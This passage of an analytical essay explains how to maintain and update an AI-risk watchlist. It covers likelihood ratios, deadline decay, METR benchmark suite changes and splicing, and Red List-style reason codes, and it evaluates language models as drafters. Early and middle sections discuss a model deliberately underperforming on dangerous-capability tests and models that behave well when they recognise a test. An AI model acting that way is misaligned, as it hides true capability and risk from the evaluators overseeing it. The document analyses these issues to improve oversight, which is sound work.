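These findings are compatible if people have different information. Suppose five raters each see one of five test results. Each result justifies raising a rating by 2 points, and all five together justify a rise of about 10. If every rater overreacts and moves by 3 points, the average also moves by 3, far less than the justified 10. A keeper who averages ratings should therefore give every rater the whole evidence file. The raters can still work without seeing one another's ratings.

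### Weak evidence that adds up

A rater can respond sensibly to each month's evidence and still end up far from the right probability. Suppose a watchlist entry gives a 20% probability that a certain model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Every month testers run a new set of comparisons, and the model does worse than expected on the dangerous tasks. This result has a 65% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false.

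The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Here it is 0.65 ÷ 0.50, or 1.3. To update, the rater converts the probability to odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 gives 0.325, which is a probability of 0.325 ÷ 1.325, or 24.5%. On a watchlist that rates in steps of ten points, this rounds back to 20%.

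If the rater starts from 20% again the next month, the same thing happens, and this can continue for years. The table compares that rater with one who keeps the unrounded number in a working file and rounds only for publication.

| Month | Correct probability | Published if the rater keeps the unrounded number | Published if the rater restarts from the rounded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20% | 20% |
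| 1 | 24.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 54.7% | 50% | 20% |

The rater in the last column reviews the evidence every month and gives a defensible reason each time, such as "one weak result, not enough to change the rating". No single review looks careless, so to catch the error, someone has to compare the current evidence with the evidence from when the rating last changed, not with last month's.

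Six results count as six pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If the testers reused the same questions every month, a model that did badly by chance in January would probably do badly again in February for the same reason. The later results would then add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 24.5%. The same problem arises when three news outlets report one incident and the rater counts it as three.

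The rater also has to count the months with normal results. The model performs normally in 35% of months if the claim is true and in 50% if it is false, so a normal result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and should lower the probability. After four suspicious results and two normal ones, the correct probability is 25.9%, but a rater who files only the suspicious ones will reach 41.7%. People who keep lists of warning signs are especially likely to make this mistake, because a month without a warning sign gives them nothing to file.

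Nobody will know that the ratio is exactly 1.3, and small errors in it accumulate. Six suspicious months would take the rating from 20% to only 31% if the true ratio were 1.1, but to 74% if it were 1.5. So the running total is better as a prompt for review than as a published rating. When it has moved ten points from the published number, the rater should thoroughly review all the evidence together.

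### How people misjudge weak and strong evidence

Experiments suggest that people who do pay attention to a single weak result tend to give it too much weight. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each with a different, known mix of suits. Participants saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the mixes so that the card ranged from almost worthless to nearly decisive as evidence.

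Participants nearly always revised their probabilities in the right direction. But they treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and they revised too little on strong evidence. An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), puts the switch from overreaction to underreaction at a card that is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

Under the formula fitted to the data, people would treat a ratio of 1.3 as about 1.4 and move from 20% to 25.6%, a percentage point too far. They would treat a ratio of 20 as about 8 and move from 20% to 66%, instead of the correct 83%. The second error is far more serious on a watchlist, where a strong result might be a developer's admission that a safeguard had failed.

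Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern outside card games when they asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much long before the outcome and too little near it.

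The pattern isn't universal either. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect several features of the evidence at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence, and their experiments support this. Augenblick and colleagues say their own theory can fail when people ignore very weak information.

Ignoring a rise of 4.5 points is the more likely mistake on a watchlist, because ratings in levels or ten-point steps can't record it. In the card experiments, participants who saw three cards at once reacted too little to the number of cards. When participants could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A keeper with a small budget could easily make the same mistake by spending it on collecting dozens of news stories instead of one good test.

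Writing down a likelihood ratio before choosing a new rating should help with both errors. The rater estimates how likely the result would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, divides the first by the second, and multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. A ratio of 20 gives a probability that many people would hesitate to write down without doing the calculation. If the rater still prefers a lower one, they should note in the entry which of the two estimates they doubt.

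People disagree about how often a well-maintained probability should change. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, treats the probability as a random walk that moves one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Starting from 50%, the walk takes 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. Starting from 20%, it takes an average of 1,600 one-point steps, but only 16 ten-point steps.

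In the discussion of the post, critics object that evidence comes in bursts, and that a different assumption gives a completely different answer. For example, if someone thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning, their probability should fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, with no large move unless the catastrophe happens. The post's author and one of the critics eventually agreed that nobody should try to hit a quota of small updates, which is sensible advice for a watchlist too.

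### Probabilities with a deadline

The critics' example has a consequence for any entry with a fixed end date. If nothing happens, the probability should fall, because there is less time left for the event. Suppose an entry gives a 20% chance that an event will happen during 2027, and the event is equally likely to strike at any point in the year. On 1 July it hasn't happened. The chance that it will happen in the rest of the year is

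remaining chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(time left ÷ original period)

where *P* is the original probability. With half the year left, this is 1 − 0.8^0.5, or 10.6%.

| Months passed without the event | Starting at 8% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 18.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15.4% | 40.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 10.6% | 29.3% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5.6% |

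A keeper who gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year in January, then copies that number forward to July, has changed the forecast without meaning to. Only six months remain, and a 20% chance in six months is equivalent to a 36% chance in a year, so the copied entry now describes an event that happens at twice the original rate. Readers who see the same number in both months will think the keeper's view hasn't changed.

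Sometimes 20% is still the right number in July. Three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise 10.6% to 20.6%, almost exactly cancelling the fall from having less time left. The reason for no change should then mention both the time and the evidence, for example "less time left, but three worrying test results since January", because the shorter time alone would have roughly halved the rating.

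AI progress often makes the assumption of a constant rate a poor one. If better models double the rate in the second half of the year, the July figure is 13.8%. If the event can happen only after a model's planned release in September, the first six months provide no evidence about it, and the rating should stay at 20%. The keeper should write down which of these patterns the rating assumes, because the right number for July depends on it.

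A quiet half-year can also be evidence about the rate. If the 20% came from an even chance that the yearly risk was 40% and an even chance that it was zero, six uneventful months make zero more likely, and the remaining chance falls to 9.8%. One commenter on the forum post says long-range forecasts usually decline steadily, with occasional, fairly large jumps upwards, so an entry that has stayed level for a year doesn't fit that pattern.

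The claim in Devlin's cyberattack entry covers the 12 months after the date last examined, which avoids some of this. Each proper examination starts a new 12-month period, so 8% can be right every time. But the period stays fixed until someone examines the entry again. If the last examination was on 1 December and no attack has happened by 1 June, a reader should take the old 8% to mean about 4% for the remaining six months, even before considering new evidence.

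### Old forecasts on surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys of AI researchers show large changes in forecasts but can't show which researchers revised theirs. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date researchers gave for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review does not establish whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

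The habit can't explain both answers, because 2047 was 24 years away, while 2061 was 43 years away when the earlier survey came out. Still, when repeated surveys have different respondents, a shift in the answers could come from people changing their minds or from the change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can track each person's revisions. Once enough of its questions have answers, it could do for AI forecasts what the Good Judgment Project did for geopolitical ones.

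Combined forecasts on forecasting websites can include numbers that people entered months ago and forgot. Metaculus, one of the largest of these sites, gives recent forecasts more weight, and its data feed now labels the combined community forecast "recency_weighted". The weighting reduces the influence of neglected forecasts without anyone having to decide which ones the forecasters still believe.

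Weighting forecasts by date is unfair to a forecaster who has checked an old number and still agrees with it. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button that lets users enter the same number again with a new date. Users can also see when they last made each prediction and sort their questions to find the oldest. Reaffirming a prediction doesn't affect a user's own score, but it gives their forecast more weight in the combined forecast.

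The dates and the sorting would be useful on any watchlist. The reaffirm button is riskier because users can press it without reading any evidence, and can even reaffirm a whole group of predictions with one click. On a question with a deadline, reaffirming a 20% forecast after six quiet months also implies that the risk has doubled. A watchlist with such a button should first show the probability that the passage of time alone would give, then require a reason for keeping the old one.

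## Telling a change in the risk from a change in the measurement

The figure behind an entry may change because the risk has changed or only because someone changed the test. The risk may also rise in a way that the test can't detect, so the figure stays flat. The keeper can tell these cases apart only by recording how testers got each figure as well as the figure itself.

### Flat figures and rising risks

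Saturated tests can hide large improvements. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of failing each of the 50 hacking exercises in Devlin's entry, and its successor has a 1% chance. The successor fails a quarter as often, but the expected score rises only from 48 to 49.5. The first model's score typically varies by more than one exercise through chance, so a single run of each can't reliably tell the two models apart.

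In May 2026, METR added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Readers who saw one model at 17 hours and another at 20 therefore knew not to rank them.

A figure also stays flat when nobody tests the newest model. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it skips some releases. An indicator defined as "the longest time horizon METR has published" can't change until METR tests another model.

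Charts can hide gaps in testing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws lines that show the best model's score so far. These lines never fall, so a flat stretch could mean that new models scored lower or that the institute hadn't tested any. A watchlist that uses a "best so far" figure should name the models tested since the last issue.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were telling tests apart from real use more often than before.

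Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5% of all tests. Its successor misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises three-quarters of the tests. Testers will see 5% again, although the successor misbehaves twice as often outside tests.

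A rater who knows how often each model recognises a test can divide the 5% by the share of tests that model doesn't recognise, which gives 10% and then 20%. This stops working when a model recognises nearly every test. If testers can't tell whether it recognises 98% or 99% of them, the answer could be off by a factor of two.

### Moving figures and unchanged risks

In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, and its estimates for old models changed as a result. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed (METR, 2026).

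A correction to the analysis can do the same. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long a task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%.

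With this curve, better results on short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, which put the 50% point further out.

Other reasonable choices also change the figures a lot. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

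Better elicitation is harder to classify than a new scoring rule. If testers use a better technique in March and discover that a model released in January can do more than they thought, the January rating was too low and the keeper should raise it. But the risk hasn't risen since January, unless the technique is new and attackers can now use it too.

Changing the software that connects a model to its tasks can also affect elicitation. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested had very similar horizons with both systems, so METR attributed most of the January changes to the tasks and to random variation.

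The number of incidents counted depends on how many are reported. If 20 AI-run attacks happen every month and victims report a quarter of them, the count is five. If a new law raises the share reported to half, the count doubles to ten with no extra attacks. The keeper can check for this by separately counting attacks that victims could rarely have hidden, such as those that shut down a hospital. If the total doubles while that count stays the same, more reporting is a likely explanation, though small attacks may have become more common.

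### How recurring AI trackers handle changes

None of the main public trackers marks every finding as changed, confirmed or not examined, but each has a practice that someone maintaining a watchlist could copy.

| Tracker | Cadence | New in each issue | Older results | Unchanged findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | A full review each year, and selected topics in the updates | The last full edition stands until the next | Phrases such as "remains difficult", sometimes with new evidence |
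| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Reports labelled by quarter, starting with the third quarter of 2025 | Scores for models from 15 developers | The highest earlier score stays in a running maximum | Names model families whose scores have stayed low |
| METR's time horizons | Irregular | Tests of some new models | After the January change, METR retested some models and published both values | A dated log of updates and a list of some untested models |
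| Future of Life Institute's index | About twice a year | Grades from an independent panel | Earlier grades stay in earlier editions | Highlights companies' progress |

The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second edition on 3 February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Because AI changes a lot in a year, two "key updates" came out between the editions. The first covered AI's abilities and the risks that come with them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management, and was meant to document what had changed since January 2025.

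The update properly reaffirms some of its unchanged findings. Bengio and colleagues write that training models to resist attacks "remains imperfect", and support this with a recent study that found more than 60,000 successful attacks. They also say that they are leaving discussion of society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to the next full report, so readers know that its omission doesn't mean that nothing has changed.

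Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, scores models on dangerous abilities and on safety, and combines the results into risk indices. In the year up to its first report, the highest index so far rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Concordia also reported that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices. This is worth publishing because readers might otherwise assume that every developer's models had become riskier.

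Concordia's hacking index may soon have little room to rise. The top score on one test of exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the maximum is 100. If the index levels off, the watchlist's keeper should check how many of the underlying tests are close to their maximum before concluding that the risk has stopped growing.

Grades can also change because the graders change. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute selects indicators and collects evidence, and a panel of independent reviewers grades AI companies. A company's grade could rise because the company improved, because the institute chose different indicators, or because a more generous reviewer joined the panel. To separate these causes, the institute could ask the current panel to grade the previous edition's evidence for a few companies without seeing the old grades.

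METR does the most to help readers when its measurements change, publishing old and new values side by side and dating each update. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were so far behind the best models of their time that new values were unlikely to affect the trend.

### Splicing an old series to a new one

A splice joins results from two versions of a test using at least one model that was tested on both. Suppose model A has a time horizon of 10 hours on an old suite and 13 hours on a new one. Model B, released four months later, was tested only on the new suite and has a time horizon of 26 hours.

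| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| Model B | Not tested | 26 hours |

The horizon doubled from A to B (26 ÷ 13). Comparing A's 10 with B's 26 overstates the growth as 2.6 times, because it includes a factor of 1.3 that comes from the new suite (13 ÷ 10).

The error would carry over into the entry's expiry date. Twofold growth in four months means a doubling time of four months, but the apparent 2.6-fold growth would give 2.9 months. Suppose the rating should change at 104 hours, two doublings above B's score. The horizon will reach that level in eight months, so a review halfway through that period is due in four months. With the wrong doubling time, the keeper would expect the crossing in 5.8 months and schedule the review in 2.9 months. Reviewing early is harmless here, but if the new suite had given lower scores than the old one, the same mistake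 would have made the review too late.

Thresholds need converting as well. If the entry says to raise the rating at 24 hours and that threshold was set for the old suite, the equivalent on the new suite is about 31 hours (24 × 1.3). B's 26 hours is above the original threshold but below the converted one.

A single bridging model is enough only if the new suite changes every model's score by the same proportion. METR's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The horizons below are in minutes.

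| Model | Old suite | New suite | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

If METR had retested only GPT-5 and multiplied Opus 4.5's old score by 1.55, its estimate for Opus 4.5 would have been 448 minutes, 40% too high. A keeper should retest several models and publish the range of ratios between new and old scores. If the ratios differ as much as these do, it is safer to start a new series and show the old one beside it.

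Even a comparison within one suite depends on which tasks the suite includes. From this version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So neither figure can be taken as the true amount of progress. Fithian's work on the same data also showed that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve.

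METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it had to combine their old values with new values for later models to calculate its long-run trend. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. The old values might be too high for the new suite, as GPT-4's was. But the trend already covers about 12 doublings, so halving the earliest values would add roughly one more and shorten the doubling time by only about 7%.

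The choice of period made a much bigger difference than the change of suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new suite, says the most relevant news is that METR's estimates of AI progress "have gotten a lot faster", and puts growth at about tenfold a year. The old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year. The new suite gave 89 days, or about 17-fold a year. Most of the drop from METR's original doubling time of seven months to 89 days therefore comes from looking only at recent models.

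METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. It added some that take people far longer and some that require more judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A keeper should track such results separately, because averaging them with programming scores would make AI look weaker at programming than it is. Comparing a time horizon from the new tasks with Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the previous suite also requires a splice.

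### What the Red List records

Conservationists have dealt with the same problem for decades. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which places species in categories from Least Concern to Extinct. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that IUCN assessors had covered 172,620 species by 2025 and found 48,646 of them threatened.

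When a species changes category, assessors record whether the change is genuine, meaning that the species' situation has improved or worsened. Other changes come from new information, a mistake in the earlier assessment, a revised classification of species or a different reading of the criteria. Finland's national list follows the same practice, and Laji.fi's *Reasons for change* explains that only genuine changes support conclusions about how species are faring.

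For example, Discover Wildlife reports that researchers in Colombia and Ecuador rediscovered four amphibians that the list had given as extinct or possibly extinct. Their categories had to change, but the change wasn't a recovery, because the animals had been there all along.

Changes in the rules can also move species between categories. IUCN has kept its criteria the same since 2001 but has updated the guidelines for applying them 16 times. Akçakaya and colleagues note that in 2022 IUCN stopped listing species as Near Threatened just because they depended on conservation work. That change could move a species to Least Concern even if its population stayed the same.

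Conservationists measure trends with the Red List Index, which counts only genuine changes in extinction risk. They also correct earlier categories using current knowledge. If assessors learn that a species was already endangered ten years ago, the index treats it as endangered then, so the discovery doesn't appear as a recent decline.

The reason for a change also affects how quickly IUCN makes it. Assessors can raise a species' threat category or correct an error without delay. They can lower the category after a genuine improvement only if the species has not met the criteria for the higher category for at least five years.

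An improvement can depend on protection that later stops. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, moved from endangered to lower risk in 1996, then lost 90% of its population and became critically endangered in 2008. A study described by Mongabay (2025) cites this as a sign that conservation work ended too soon. An AI watchlist could require two thorough reviews in a row before lowering a rating because of a new safeguard, and should then list the safeguard as an assumption.

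IUCN is also better than most AI trackers at showing which unchanged entries someone has examined. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, published the names of species it had reassessed for the 2026 update, including the emperor penguin. Announcements also mention reassessments that left a species' category unchanged, such as the one that kept Queen Alexandra's birdwing, the world's largest butterfly, as Endangered. The Red List labels assessments more than ten years old as needing an update.

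Ten years would be far too long for AI. If the correct rating changes for 5% of indicators each month, it will have changed at least once for 99.8% of them within ten years. The Red List also relies on thousands of assessors and reviewers, while an AI watchlist may have two.

Its treatment of missing evidence is easier to copy. If the data give no indication of how threatened a species is, assessors list it as Data Deficient. If the data narrow the possibilities, assessors choose one category and document the range of plausible ones. An AI watchlist entry that relies on a saturated test often stays at "low" when "low to high" would be more accurate.

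### Reason codes for an AI watchlist

The codes below adapt the Red List's distinction to AI. Every entry gets at least one code in every issue, even if its rating hasn't changed.

| Code | When to use it | What it says about the trend in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An ability, a safeguard or a threat has changed since the last examination | The risk rose or fell |
| Time | Less time is left before the claim's deadline | Nothing |
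| Knowledge | New evidence, better elicitation or a corrected mistake shows that the old rating was wrong | Nothing until the keeper restates the old rating |
| Method | The test, the scoring or the definition of a level has changed | Nothing until the keeper splices the results |
| Judgment | A rater has weighed much the same evidence differently | Nothing |
| Reaffirmed | A rater examined the evidence and it supports the old rating | No change large enough to move the rating |
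| Can't tell | A rater examined the evidence, but the test is saturated, nobody has tested the newest model or the model may have recognised the test | Nothing |
| Carried over | Nobody has examined the evidence | Nothing |

To choose between "risk" and "knowledge", the rater can ask what the old rating would have been with today's evidence about that earlier date. Suppose an entry gave 8% in December. In March, testers find that better tools would have let December's best model complete several more hacking exercises, and the rater decides the December rating should have been 11%. A stronger model has also come out since December, which raises the current rating to 14%.

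Of the six-point rise from 8% to 14%, three points are "knowledge" (the correction of December's estimate to 11%) and three are "risk" (the increase since then). The entry can read "14% (December: 8%, restated as 11%)", and a chart of the trend should go from 11% to 14%. A reader who saw only 8% and 14% would think the risk had nearly doubled in three months, when it had risen by about a quarter.

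Sometimes nobody can restate the old rating, for example because the developer has withdrawn the old model and no other model has taken both tests. The keeper should then use "method" and leave a visible gap in the chart's line.

If an entry has the code "can't tell" for two issues in a row, the keeper needs a harder test, access to the untested model, or a different indicator.

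## Using language models to draft the update

A language model can examine all 40 entries of the invented watchlist every month, which would take a person ten hours. It can also copy an old judgment forward in wording that looks new. The safest approach is to give the drafting model dated evidence without the old rating, then compare its new rating with the old one in a separate step. Experiments on other tasks support parts of this approach, but they don't test all of it on a watchlist.

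### How old judgments get into a draft

To update the cyberattack entry, a program first searches for new test results and incident reports. A model then matches each result or report to the relevant entries, proposes a rating for each entry and writes the reasons for the rating.

Including the previous issue in the prompt shows the model what format to use, but the model can then produce a plausible February issue by changing the dates in January's. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to AI agents that could revise their forecasts each day. In early runs, agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then went through the following days without revising them. The researchers had to add prompts that encouraged updates.

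A model can also treat its own earlier output as evidence. Suppose the January issue gives a figure of 8% and a news site reports it. In February the model finds that article and cites it in the draft as a reason to keep 8%. The article looks like independent support, but it only repeats the January figure. An agent's private notes can cause the same problem. Goel and colleagues saw models treat reasons from their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

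Rewording makes copied judgments harder to spot. A language model can reword "Existing defences keep the risk low" as "Strong safeguards continue to contain the threat" without anyone checking the defences. The ten-word test that Steinkamp and colleagues used on medical notes would not detect the copying.

A model may also correct part of an entry and leave the rest wrong. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent recorded in its notes that it was in a bathroom and that a pot there held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the notes corrected the room but not the pot's contents, and that mistake remained through several more updates. A single example can't show how often this happens, but a watchlist entry with a new test score and an old, false assumption about filters would also look freshly revised.

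### The MIT pilot

The closest published test of the matching step comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers worked independently, followed the same instructions as the models and used only the incident reports. They then settled their disagreements, and MIT scored the models against the agreed answers.

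Each incident needed five classifications: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad area of risk and a narrower subcategory. MIT measured agreement on severity and the AI Act level with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the AI Act level.

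With the original prompt, several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, cause and broad area, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act level. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on every classification. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newly selected model and revised prompts, and to run a larger study.

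This is encouraging but weak evidence. MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to develop them, so it plans to set aside other incidents for a proper check. For three of the five classifications, one incident changes the share of matching answers by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared their answers with the agreed ones but compared the reviewers' answers with each other. The agreed answers should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt, so a model could match the human figure and still be less accurate than a single reviewer.

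MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 answered consistently 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. If models varied this much on the 40-entry watchlist, repeated runs would disagree on two or three entries with Opus 4.6 and about 12 with Haiku 4.5. The correct rating changes for only two entries in a typical month, so even Opus 4.6 could produce as many false changes as real ones.

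### Do models stick to a number in the prompt?

Some models follow a number in the prompt almost completely. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts stated a count two above the true number and others a count two below it. When the stated count was four higher, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The counts from the two Gemini models changed by about 0.2 or less, but they missed many errors with every prompt.

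In one case, GPT-4o found one real error in a passage that contained four. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. In a second test, on 83 passages, stating the true count raised the models' average score for counting errors by 0.22, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. So if a prompt includes an estimate of 8% and the model proposes 8%, the match is a poor measure of how well it read the evidence.

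The prompts said each passage had "exactly" that many errors, so the models may simply have been following instructions, as Yang acknowledges. An old rating labelled "last month's estimate" might have a smaller effect.

How strongly language models anchor varies with the model and the prompt. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, question, wording and other reasonable choices. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that large, advanced models forecast simple number series almost rationally, while smaller ones made mistakes like people's. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even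 when they were accurate. This is a concern for a watchlist because most of its ratings are uncertain.

A keeper can test a drafting model by running it on the same evidence with a false "last rating" of 3% in some runs and 20% in others. This is much easier than a trial with human raters, because each run can start with no memory of the others.

### Do models stick to their own answers?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the second prompt showed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. When the advice contradicted the first answer, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers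 less often when the prompt showed them. All three models are now well out of date.

Even with its earlier answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to contrary advice, moving about 2.6 times as far as the correct calculation required. A drafting model that can't see the old rating might likewise overreact to one alarming news story.

Newer models give mixed results. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models kept their first answer after new information had changed the correct one. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of cases on one type of reasoning task and 5% on another, while GPT-5-mini rarely did so on either. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a more general check: if a model uses evidence properly, its revisions should not be predictable from its starting belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined revisions in this way and found that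 models overreacted to new data rather than sticking to their first views. A keeper therefore can't assume that a model will always err towards leaving ratings unchanged.

### Do models revise forecasts well?

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared models' revisions with those of human forecasters on 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models revised their forecasts too little, and giving them all the earlier news didn't help. They were very small, and newer models have long since surpassed them, but one result suggests an easy improvement. The best Llama-based model agreed with the human forecasters on the direction of a revision 34% of the time when the direction was calculated from two separate probabilities, and 49% of the time when the model was simply asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down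 or not at all. Auditors also did better when their instructions focused on the direction of change.

Goel and colleagues tested much stronger models on 330 questions about events in early 2026. In one experiment, they gave five models the same poor set of starting forecasts. By the end, none had reached even the score for making no forecasts, which was zero, although the agents had information that their forecasts were scoring badly. In another experiment, GPT-5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time when it updated its forecasts day by day, and 31.2% when it researched each question from scratch the day before the answer became known. The from-scratch run also took the questions one at a time, so the old forecasts may not explain the whole gap.

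Removing the agents' memory made all three models tested without it less accurate, even though these results seem to favour starting from nothing each month. When a search found only weak evidence, agents with memory often kept a sensible forecast, while those without it drifted towards plausible but unsupported answers.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast each of 230 events on several dates, with and without a notebook from the previous date. The notebook improved the average Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. It also cut the cost per forecast by a median of 24% for the five models with price data.

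New evidence mattered more than the notebook. Without notebooks, Brier scores improved by an average of 0.071 when the most new evidence was recorded between dates, and by 0.007 when the least was. The best model still did worse than prices on a betting market, scoring 0.546 against 0.498 (lower is better). The prices may have reflected information that the models lacked.

The notebooks contained both the old evidence and the old probability. In FutureSim, removing the agents' memory removed their notes, but a separate file still listed their latest forecasts. So neither experiment tests the most promising option for a watchlist, which is to keep the old evidence and hide the old probability.

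Organising the evidence can also help some models. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had models keep a running probability and a summary of the evidence on each side while they researched a question. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, but did not help GPT-5.4.

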